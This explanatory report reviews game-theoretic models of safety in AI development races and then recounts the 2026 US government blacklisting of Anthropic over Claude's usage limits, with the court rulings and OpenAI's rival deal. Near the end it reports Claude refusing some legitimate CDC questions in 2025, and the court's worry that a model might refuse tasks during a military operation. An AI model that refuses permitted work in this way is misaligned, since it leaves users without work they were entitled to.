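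| Chance of a setback | Better for the developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 0.78 | Safe work | Safe work |

Han and colleagues call the middle range the dilemma zone. In this zone, all developers would be better off if everyone worked safely, but any developer that did so would lose to a faster rival. They argue that regulators should push for safety only in this zone, because above it developers are careful out of self-interest, and below it slowing them down does more harm than good.

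This argument counts only the developers' earnings. In a supplement to the paper, a setback also hurts the safe rival, and the thresholds in a short race stay the same, but neither version includes harm to the public. Under the model, developers should therefore choose speed when the chance of disaster is one in four, which would be strange advice if the disaster killed people outside the industry. Counting those people's losses would lower the first threshold and widen the dilemma zone.

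Some remedies that work in other games do little in this one. Starting safe and then copying a rival's last move often sustains cooperation when players meet repeatedly, but here it leaves the upper threshold at 0.78, because the unsafe rival's early lead is enough to win. Catching unsafe developers and taking away their market benefit for that round also has little effect, because the prize is much larger than that benefit. A penalty or reward has to be substantial compared with the prize to change what developers do.

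The results differ when the end of the race is so far off that ordinary sales matter more than winning. Safe conduct then spreads more easily, and the chance of being caught acting unsafely matters more than speed. Developers that believe the race will end soon therefore have more reason to cut corners than those that expect a long one.

### Adding recognition to the race

None of these studies includes the kind of recognition that a summit host or government gives. The following example extends the two-developer race and does not come from the published work.

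Suppose recognition is worth R = 0.1 per round, again as a multiple of B/W. Assume that the prize is large enough to make the smaller payoffs negligible, and that a developer keeps its recognition even after a setback. An institution could give recognition under three rules.

**Only safe developers receive it.** A safe developer gains R against either kind of rival, which adds 2R to its total:

1/2 + 2R > (1 − p)3s/2, so p > 1 − (1 + 4R)/(3s) = 1 − 1.4/4.5 = 0.69.

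**Every signatory of a pledge receives it, whatever its conduct.** Both developers sign, so 2R appears on both sides and cancels out:

1/2 + 2R > (1 − p)3s/2 + 2R, so p > 1 − 1/(3s) = 0.78.

**Whoever is ahead receives it, and developers that are level split it.** A safe developer gets R/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets R against a safe rival and R/2 against an unsafe one:

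1/2 + R/2 > (1 − p)3s/2 + 3R/2, so p > 1 − (1 − 2R)/(3s) = 1 − 0.8/4.5 = 0.82.

The dilemma zone therefore shrinks when developers are recognized for safe conduct and grows when they are recognized for being ahead. Hosts have used four bases of selection. Demonstrated safety practice corresponds to the rule with the 0.69 threshold, and capability corresponds to the rule with the 0.82 threshold. Selecting developers for signing a pledge that nobody checks doesn't change the size of the zone, and neither does selecting by nationality if both developers come from an eligible country.

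The effect is small, however, because rewarding only safe developers changes the outcome only if the chance of a setback is between 0.69 and 0.78. Removing the dilemma zone completely would require 1 + 4R to equal 3, so R would have to be 0.5. Recognition would then be worth as much as the half of the prize that a safe developer gets when its rival is also safe. A photograph with a president is unlikely to be worth that much, though a large government contract might be.

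The institution also has to judge developers correctly. If it misjudged both safe and unsafe developers one time in four, the benefit would halve and the threshold would be 0.73.

The assumption that recognition survives a setback matters a great deal. If a setback destroyed it, the thresholds would be as follows.

| Who receives recognition | Threshold if it survives a setback | Threshold if a setback destroys it |
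|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Safe developers only | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Every signatory | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Whoever is ahead | 0.82 | 0.77 |

A summit host that cannot tell in advance which companies are careful could therefore still do some good by reliably withdrawing recognition when something goes wrong, because every signatory would then have something to lose. But companies have to believe the threat, and hosts have so far given them little reason to.

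### Rewards and punishments between developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which the developers themselves can reward or punish one another by changing each other's speed. A developer might lend staff to a safe rival, share knowledge with it, or report an unsafe rival to the authorities. Rewarding or punishing a rival slows the developer that does it.

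A developer that is safe and rewards other safe developers can spread against unsafe ones when p > 1 − (1 + gain − loss)/(3s), where the gain is the speed the reward adds and the loss is the speed the giver gives up. In one of the paper's examples, a gain of 3 and a loss of 1.5 lower the threshold from 0.78 to 0.44. But that gain is very large, at three times a safe developer's normal speed. A gain of 0.3 and a loss of 0.2 would lower the threshold only to 0.76.

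Rewards also have a free-rider problem. A safe developer that accepts help without giving any does better than one that gives, so generous developers stay rare. They are still useful, because they can displace unsafe developers before less generous safe ones displace them. Governments and nonprofits have an advantage in giving rewards because they aren't in the race and lose no speed by doing so. But governments could free-ride too, if each left the expensive work of checking companies to the others.

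Punishment usually reduced unsafe conduct more than rewards did. It could help even when it slowed the punisher as much as its rival. When the punishment stopped both developers completely, the dilemma zone disappeared.

When the risk was low, strong punishment that did little harm to the punisher suppressed fast work that would have left the developers better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards did not have this effect. The researchers conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that punishment may work better once the risk is clearly high.

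This somewhat supports starting with recognition for AI companies, because nobody knows the value of p for a frontier model. But the worry about over-regulation again comes from counting only the developers' earnings, so anyone who expects a setback to seriously harm the public has less reason to avoid punishment.

### Pledges backed by penalties

Voluntary commitments could avoid over-regulation by penalising only companies that had agreed to be safe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) added this option to the race model. Each developer decides before the race whether to commit, and the agreement holds only if both do. A developer that commits and then cuts corners is slowed down as a penalty, but one that refuses to commit faces no penalty however unsafe it is.

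This arrangement produced less unsafe conduct than punishment alone in most of the dilemma zone, and it left developers free to move fast when the risk was low. Part of the reason is that signatories who otherwise act safely also cut corners when a rival refuses to sign, so refusing gives the rival no advantage. Safety was similar in a variant where signatories stayed safe whatever the rival did, so the result does not depend entirely on the threat to cut corners.

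The AI companies that weakened their promises to pause also moved towards making their restraint depend on what rivals do. Judging by the model, a pledge with such a condition can still work. But signatories in the model face a penalty for cheating, and the White House and Seoul pledges had none.

The size of the penalty matters. When punishing hurt the punisher a lot compared with its effect on the cheat, some developers signed, cut corners anyway and did well enough to persist. In another version, an institution such as the European Union or the United Nations imposed the penalty. Cutting a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 1, the speed of an honest developer, worked less well in the dilemma zone than cutting it to 0.5. Penalties should therefore leave a company that breaks a pledge worse off than if it had kept its word, since taking away only what it gained by cheating may not be enough.

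Han and colleagues also assume that someone notices every breach. In practice, the penalty would have to be larger to make up for the breaches that nobody catches.

### Media as a "soft regulator"

Even without legal power, journalists can penalise a company if customers act on their reporting. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) modelled this in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* with a population of AI creators and a population of users. Each creator decides whether to pay extra to make its product safe, and users decide whether to adopt it. The creators don't race each other in this model.

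Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow one of two kinds of media. Good media investigate and are right with probability q, but following them has a cost. Bad media are free to follow but no more accurate than a coin toss.

A calculation from the model's payoffs shows why the media's accuracy matters. Each adoption is worth 0.4 to a creator. If all users follow media that are right 90% of the time, a safe product earns 0.36 on average and an unsafe one 0.04. Creators will then give up as much as 0.32 to make a product safe. If the media are right only 60% of the time, the difference falls to 0.08, and most safety work is no longer worthwhile for creators.

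In the simulations, safe products and wide adoption could survive only if safety cost creators less than about 0.25 and good reporting cost users less than about 0.35. The less accurate the media were, the lower these costs had to be.

Even within the limits, success was not certain. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixtures of behaviour, and 38.6% of them ended with every product unsafe and nobody adopting any. In one setting, this collapse happened when 45% of creators started out safe but not when half did. Smaller simulated populations could recover because creators or users occasionally tried something different.

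The populations that avoided collapse went through cycles. Good reporting made products safer, so users stopped paying for reports and adopted every product. Creators then began neglecting safety again, which made the reports useful again. Customers might similarly stop checking AI companies if well-known institutions endorse them and a few years pass without incident.

If a host chose its guests for reasons unrelated to safety, its invitations are like the bad media, because buyers can follow them without effort but learn nothing about safety from them. A safety index is closer to the good media, but someone has to pay for the research and buyers have to read the index.

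Media companies also have interests of their own. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, treated commentators as self-interested and added regulators to the model. Investigating is worthwhile for a commentator when

(share of users who follow commentators) × (chance that a report without investigation is wrong) × (reputation gained by being right + reputation lost by being wrong) > cost of investigating.

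If all users follow the commentators, half of all guesses are wrong, and the gain and loss in reputation are both 1, then the left side is 1, so a commentator will investigate if it costs 0.5 but not if it costs 5. In the simulations, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when commentators had little reputation to gain or lose. Summit hosts may be in a similar position. A host rarely suffers for inviting a careless company, so the host has little reason to spend much on checking.

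When commentators investigated developers successfully, developers behaved well and regulators stopped making an effort. Regulators had a reason to keep working when commentators investigated them instead. An outside group that wants lasting oversight might therefore do well to grade governments as well as companies.

Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles in a single round. The results mostly resembled the theory's predictions, but the model playing the developer was less safe than predicted when commentators investigated regulators. The experiment is weak evidence about real institutions because it mainly shows how chatbots respond to a table of payoffs.

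### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of the race on people recruited online. They paired participants and told each one to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, a participant could take one safe step or one and a half unsafe steps. Unsafe steps also earned more money immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each later round.

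The participant who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had taken unsafe steps might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For s = 1.5, these maximums fall into the three zones of the original model, even after allowing for the experiment's smaller prize.

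The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, but these failed. They expected safer choices with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Unsafe choices from the second round on | What the original model predicts |
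|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | Unsafe |
| 60% | 56% | Unsafe |
| 90% | 56% | Safe |

Under the model, people should switch to safe play at the highest risk, but participants did not. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first two had behaved. This group made more unsafe choices, but 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe choices was not statistically significant in regressions that accounted for nationality, other traits and the influence of paired participants on each other.

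The more interesting results come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers decided on after their predictions failed. The main regressions covered 338 participants. In the simpler regressions, a participant's odds of choosing an unsafe step more than doubled if their rival had done so in the previous round. A separate analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless throughout, found a weaker link that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). That analysis may understate the link. Participants did not choose their partners, so some pairs may have become reckless because the two people reacted to each other, and adjusting for a pair's overall recklessness would remove part of that effect.

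The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Participants who were behind made more unsafe choices than those who were ahead, but in the regressions this pattern appeared only after a round in which both players had played safe. It was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, being behind was not associated with more unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these results are associations, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race, not just the previous round.

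### Would excluding laggards make them less safe?

A company that governments leave out might decide that it can only earn a place by catching up, and cut safety work to do so. The experiment gives this worry weak support at most, because the effect of being behind was fragile and the experiment included nothing like a summit where a host could exclude participants.

The better-supported finding is that people responded to a rival's unsafe choices by making unsafe choices themselves. If companies do the same, a host that pushes one laggard to neglect safety could also make the companies it invited less careful. A government that cares about safety at the leading developers therefore has a reason to care how the others behave.

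The worked example gives a stronger reason not to choose guests by their position in the race. Recognizing whoever is ahead makes the prize larger, which encourages even developers that don't fear falling behind to work unsafely.

Hosts would do better to recognise any developer that passes the same safety checks, however advanced its models are. A company in sixth place could then gain standing without first overtaking the other five. Honouring laggards whatever they do would be like recognising every signatory, which leaves the threshold unchanged.

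### From two players to an industry

The AI industry has more than two serious competitors, and this makes safety harder to sustain. Han and colleagues extend their race to N developers and find that the upper threshold becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. With s = 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.78 for two developers to 0.94 for five. A single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. The lower threshold stays at 0.33, so the dilemma zone grows.

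Recognition has a larger effect in this bigger race. If the example above is extended to five developers and each safe one receives 0.1, safe conduct spreads when 1/5 + 5 × 0.1 > (1 − p) × 1.5 × 2.28. Recognition therefore lowers the threshold for p from 0.94 to 0.80. A safe developer has little chance of winning the prize against many rivals, so recognition makes up more of its expected earnings. But an honour that all five developers hold might be worth less to each than one that only two hold.

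The model's least realistic assumption may be that the winner takes everything. Several AI developers have become extremely valuable at the same time, so coming second still pays well. If the slower of two developers keeps a fifth of the prize, the condition becomes 1/2 + 0.2 × 1.5 > (1 − p)(0.8 × 1.5 + 0.75), and the upper threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.59, a much bigger change than recognition produces. This calculation also extends the published model. It suggests that governments could do more for safety by keeping the market open to several developers than by handing out invitations.

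Companies also differ from the volunteers in the experiment, who could lose a few pounds in races that took minutes. A company has investors, staff who may object to unsafe work, and a reputation it will need for years after any one release. Those pressures could make it more or less careful, and the experiment cannot show which.

The volunteers also saw exactly what their rival had done in each round. AI companies usually have to guess, and a company that wrongly believes its rivals are cutting corners on safety may start doing the same. Trustworthy reports that a competitor is still doing its safety tests could prevent some of these reactions, so companies have their own reason to want outside evaluators in each other's laboratories.

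## What happened when a government penalised a company for keeping its restrictions?

In February 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal agencies and military contractors, after the company refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use its Claude models. A federal court has since struck down most of these measures, but an appeals court let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems. Anthropic lost some business but kept growing. This is the clearest case so far of a government withdrawing recognition from a frontier developer, though the dispute was about how a customer may use a model, and only indirectly about the model's safety.

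### The contract and the two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser rules than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets by themselves.

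In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law does not address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. He also said Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons work in which a mistake could kill. Better models might one day resolve the objection about weapons, but not the one about surveillance. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

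Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

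### The blacklist

The next afternoon, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. This went much further than ending a contract, since a company that sold boots to the army, for example, would have had to stop using Claude for its payroll.

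The government's personnel office obeyed the same day by blocking Claude, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within a week. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memo that justified the designation. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, he emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

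### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in San Francisco over one designation and in Washington over the other, because Congress had assigned challenges under the newer law to the Washington appeals court.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, as the court read the law |
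| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, its judges did not want to manage how the military gets AI during an active conflict, and thought the financial risk to one company was "relatively contained". As a result, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic could sell to other agencies but not to the Pentagon, and military contractors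 could use Claude except in their Pentagon work.

Lin made her decision final in August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a chance to respond and gone beyond what section 3252 allows. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The official could do so because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) took the reaffirmation as a sign that the administration was divided over the company.

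The Washington court then upheld that designation. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The wider bans are not in force for now, which leaves only the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude.

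### The government's case

Hegseth mainly argued that a private company must not hold a veto over lawful military operations, because Congress and elected leaders decide what the armed forces may do and Amodei was not elected. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon that appears in the Washington docket. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that commanders can't plan around an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

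In his memo, Michael also raised a technical concern that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

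The government's technical concern turned out to be weak. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence to Lin that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before installing it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, which left only their claim that the government could not trust Anthropic.

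The Washington majority made a stronger version of the argument. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes its view that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. A future Claude might therefore refuse a task during an operation even if everyone at Anthropic meant well. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably guard against this by cutting ties with Anthropic completely.

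### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for speaking out. Lin agreed, largely because of what officials had written at the time. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology in a post, and Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked under the same two restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk, then punished Anthropic the day after Amodei's public refusal.

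The Washington majority disagreed about the motive. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and would not have done so merely because the company supports AI regulation. That plausibly explains the exclusion from Pentagon systems, since a customer that wants a model without restrictions has an obvious reason to drop a supplier that insists on them. But it doesn't explain why the Department of Veterans Affairs had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor couldn't use it for unrelated work. Lin's explanation fits those measures much better. The courts mostly ruled on different measures, so both could have reached the right result despite disagreeing about why the government acted.

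Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought Congress wrote the 2018 law to address deliberate deception and did not mean it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and being treated as a security risk.

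### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the posts by Trump and Hegseth. The contract wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the clause that Anthropic had refused. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, OpenAI also barred the Pentagon from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as scoring citizens' behaviour.

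OpenAI said that these limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Those in a usage policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with three red lines |
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic does not control | Only in the cloud, and not on devices such as drones |
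| Can the company see a forbidden use? | No | Yes, through software that screens requests |
| Can it stop one? | Only by enforcing the contract | Yes, through safety software that it runs and updates |

OpenAI has a good point about detection, because Anthropic could not read what military users typed and would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or a news report. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved.

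But OpenAI's right to refuse looks weaker. If government lawyers decided that a surveillance programme was legal, the Pentagon could argue that "all lawful purposes" covered it, whereas Anthropic's terms banned mass surveillance whether or not it was legal. On weapons, the published contract cites a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of autonomous systems, which is much softer than a ban. Keeping the models in the cloud helps, though a drone with a good data link could still query a model there. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater", but he had just lost a customer to OpenAI, and outsiders cannot test the protections.

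The comparison also casts doubt on the Pentagon's stated fear. OpenAI runs and updates safety software while the military is using its model, so it has more technical power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. Yet the Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI and blacklisted Anthropic. It seems to have cared more about whether a company agreed to the clause, and perhaps about how publicly the company argued over it.

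### Business lost and gained

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in the first weeks, worried about what might happen to them if they kept using Claude. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military.

Anthropic told the court that the full blacklist would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, so the predicted loss was at least 20 times as large. By that estimate, the government could hurt Anthropic far more by scaring off other customers than by ending its own contract.

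The wider bans were in force for only four weeks before Lin blocked them. Even so, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has a reason to emphasise harm in court, and the loss is hard to see in the accounts it gave investors. Its prospectus of 26 October showed rapidly growing sales (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, which includes the four weeks of the full blacklist.

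These figures do not prove that the blacklist was harmless. Government lawyers cited Anthropic's growth in the spring as evidence that the label had not damaged its reputation, but Lin gave this little weight because she had already blocked most of the measures by then. Anthropic might also have grown faster without the dispute. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, but by then export controls had also forced it to withdraw two models, and its rivals had released new ones. A better test would compare Anthropic's sales to companies that work for the government with its sales to similar companies that don't, but nobody outside Anthropic has the data.

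Some of the cost may come later. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns that customers might ask for extra contractual protection because of the dispute. Investors seem to have accepted the risk, given the record share sale in November.

Whatever work Anthropic lost went to its competitors, including OpenAI at the Pentagon, but they have not said how much it was worth. The penalty seems to have mostly moved business from one leading developer to another and done little for smaller ones.

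### Support from rivals

Several of those competitors nevertheless took Anthropic's side. Microsoft supported it in the San Francisco case. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington, and OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain risk. OpenAI could want the Pentagon's business and still oppose the label, because a government that can blacklist one supplier over contract terms can do the same to another. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared this.

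The other supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. The American Federation of Teachers also joined a brief, but Anthropic had helped fund its AI academy, so the union's support is weaker evidence of independent opinion than the officers' or the judges'.

### Amodei's return to the White House

On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump had vowed never to do business with Anthropic again, Amodei met senior White House officials. Anthropic described the talks as "productive and constructive". Ten days earlier the company had announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at hacking, and had briefed several agencies on it. News outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use the model. By late September Amodei was dining with Trump and was on the guest list for a White House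 lunch on AI, four days after the Washington court had ruled against his company.

Anthropic had kept both restrictions in the meantime. Officials wanted to talk to it because it had a model they needed to use and to defend against. They had also chosen summit guests mainly by capability, and here capability was enough to restore Anthropic's access to the president while one of his departments still treated the company as a security risk.

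### What other developers could learn

A developer watching this dispute might conclude that it should accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers. Anthropic survived because it had many other customers, could pay for two lawsuits and had a model that the government badly wanted. A small developer that made half its sales to defence contractors might not have lasted the four weeks until the injunction. Threatening a blacklist is therefore likely to work best on companies less able to resist than Anthropic.

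Companies might also learn to object quietly. If Lin was right about the motive, Amodei's public statements brought on the punishment, and a company that kept the same limits in a private contract might have avoided it. Private limits would be bad for outsiders, who would no longer know which companies had them or when they gave them up. In a brief, 38 employees of major AI companies similarly warned that the measures would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI in public.

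Hegseth had spelled out the penalty two days before Amodei refused, so Anthropic knew that refusing could be very expensive. This makes the refusal a costly signal to outsiders, which signing a summit pledge is not. But it is evidence only about these two uses, and does not show that Anthropic is equally firm about everything else.

### Limits on use and the safety of a model

Usage restrictions limit what customers may do with a model. Making the model itself safe is separate work that includes testing it for dangerous abilities, training it not to deceive people and protecting its weights from theft. A developer can do either without the other. For example, a company could ban military customers but neglect to test its models for dangerous abilities.

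Anthropic's own conduct shows that limits on how a model is used are separate from promises about how it is built. On 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, the company published a new safety policy that dropped its most demanding promise about building models, an unconditional promise to pause dangerous development. That same week it kept two limits on use, at great risk to its business.

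The Pentagon did not object to Anthropic's safety testing either. At the February meeting, Hegseth never claimed that the models were unsafe or insecure, so the dispute is poor evidence on whether governments punish developers for careful engineering. In the race model, a penalty on careful developers would raise the level of risk needed before safe work spreads. But the government's penalty limited Anthropic's customers, and did not slow its research or give its rivals a lead.

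Anthropic limited Claude's use in weapons partly because its own tests had persuaded it that Claude would make mistakes. A government that punishes a supplier for acting on such results gives other suppliers a reason not to look for them.

The Washington ruling may matter more, because the majority counted training a model as a way of manipulating it and held that the company's intentions make no difference. Developers routinely train models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons, and the models sometimes refuse legitimate users too. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some questions from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem, and government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident against the company. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon might be able to exclude a developer because its safety training could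 interfere with a mission. If the full court rehears the case and adopts Henderson's narrower reading, developers that openly disclose such training would face a much lower risk of exclusion.
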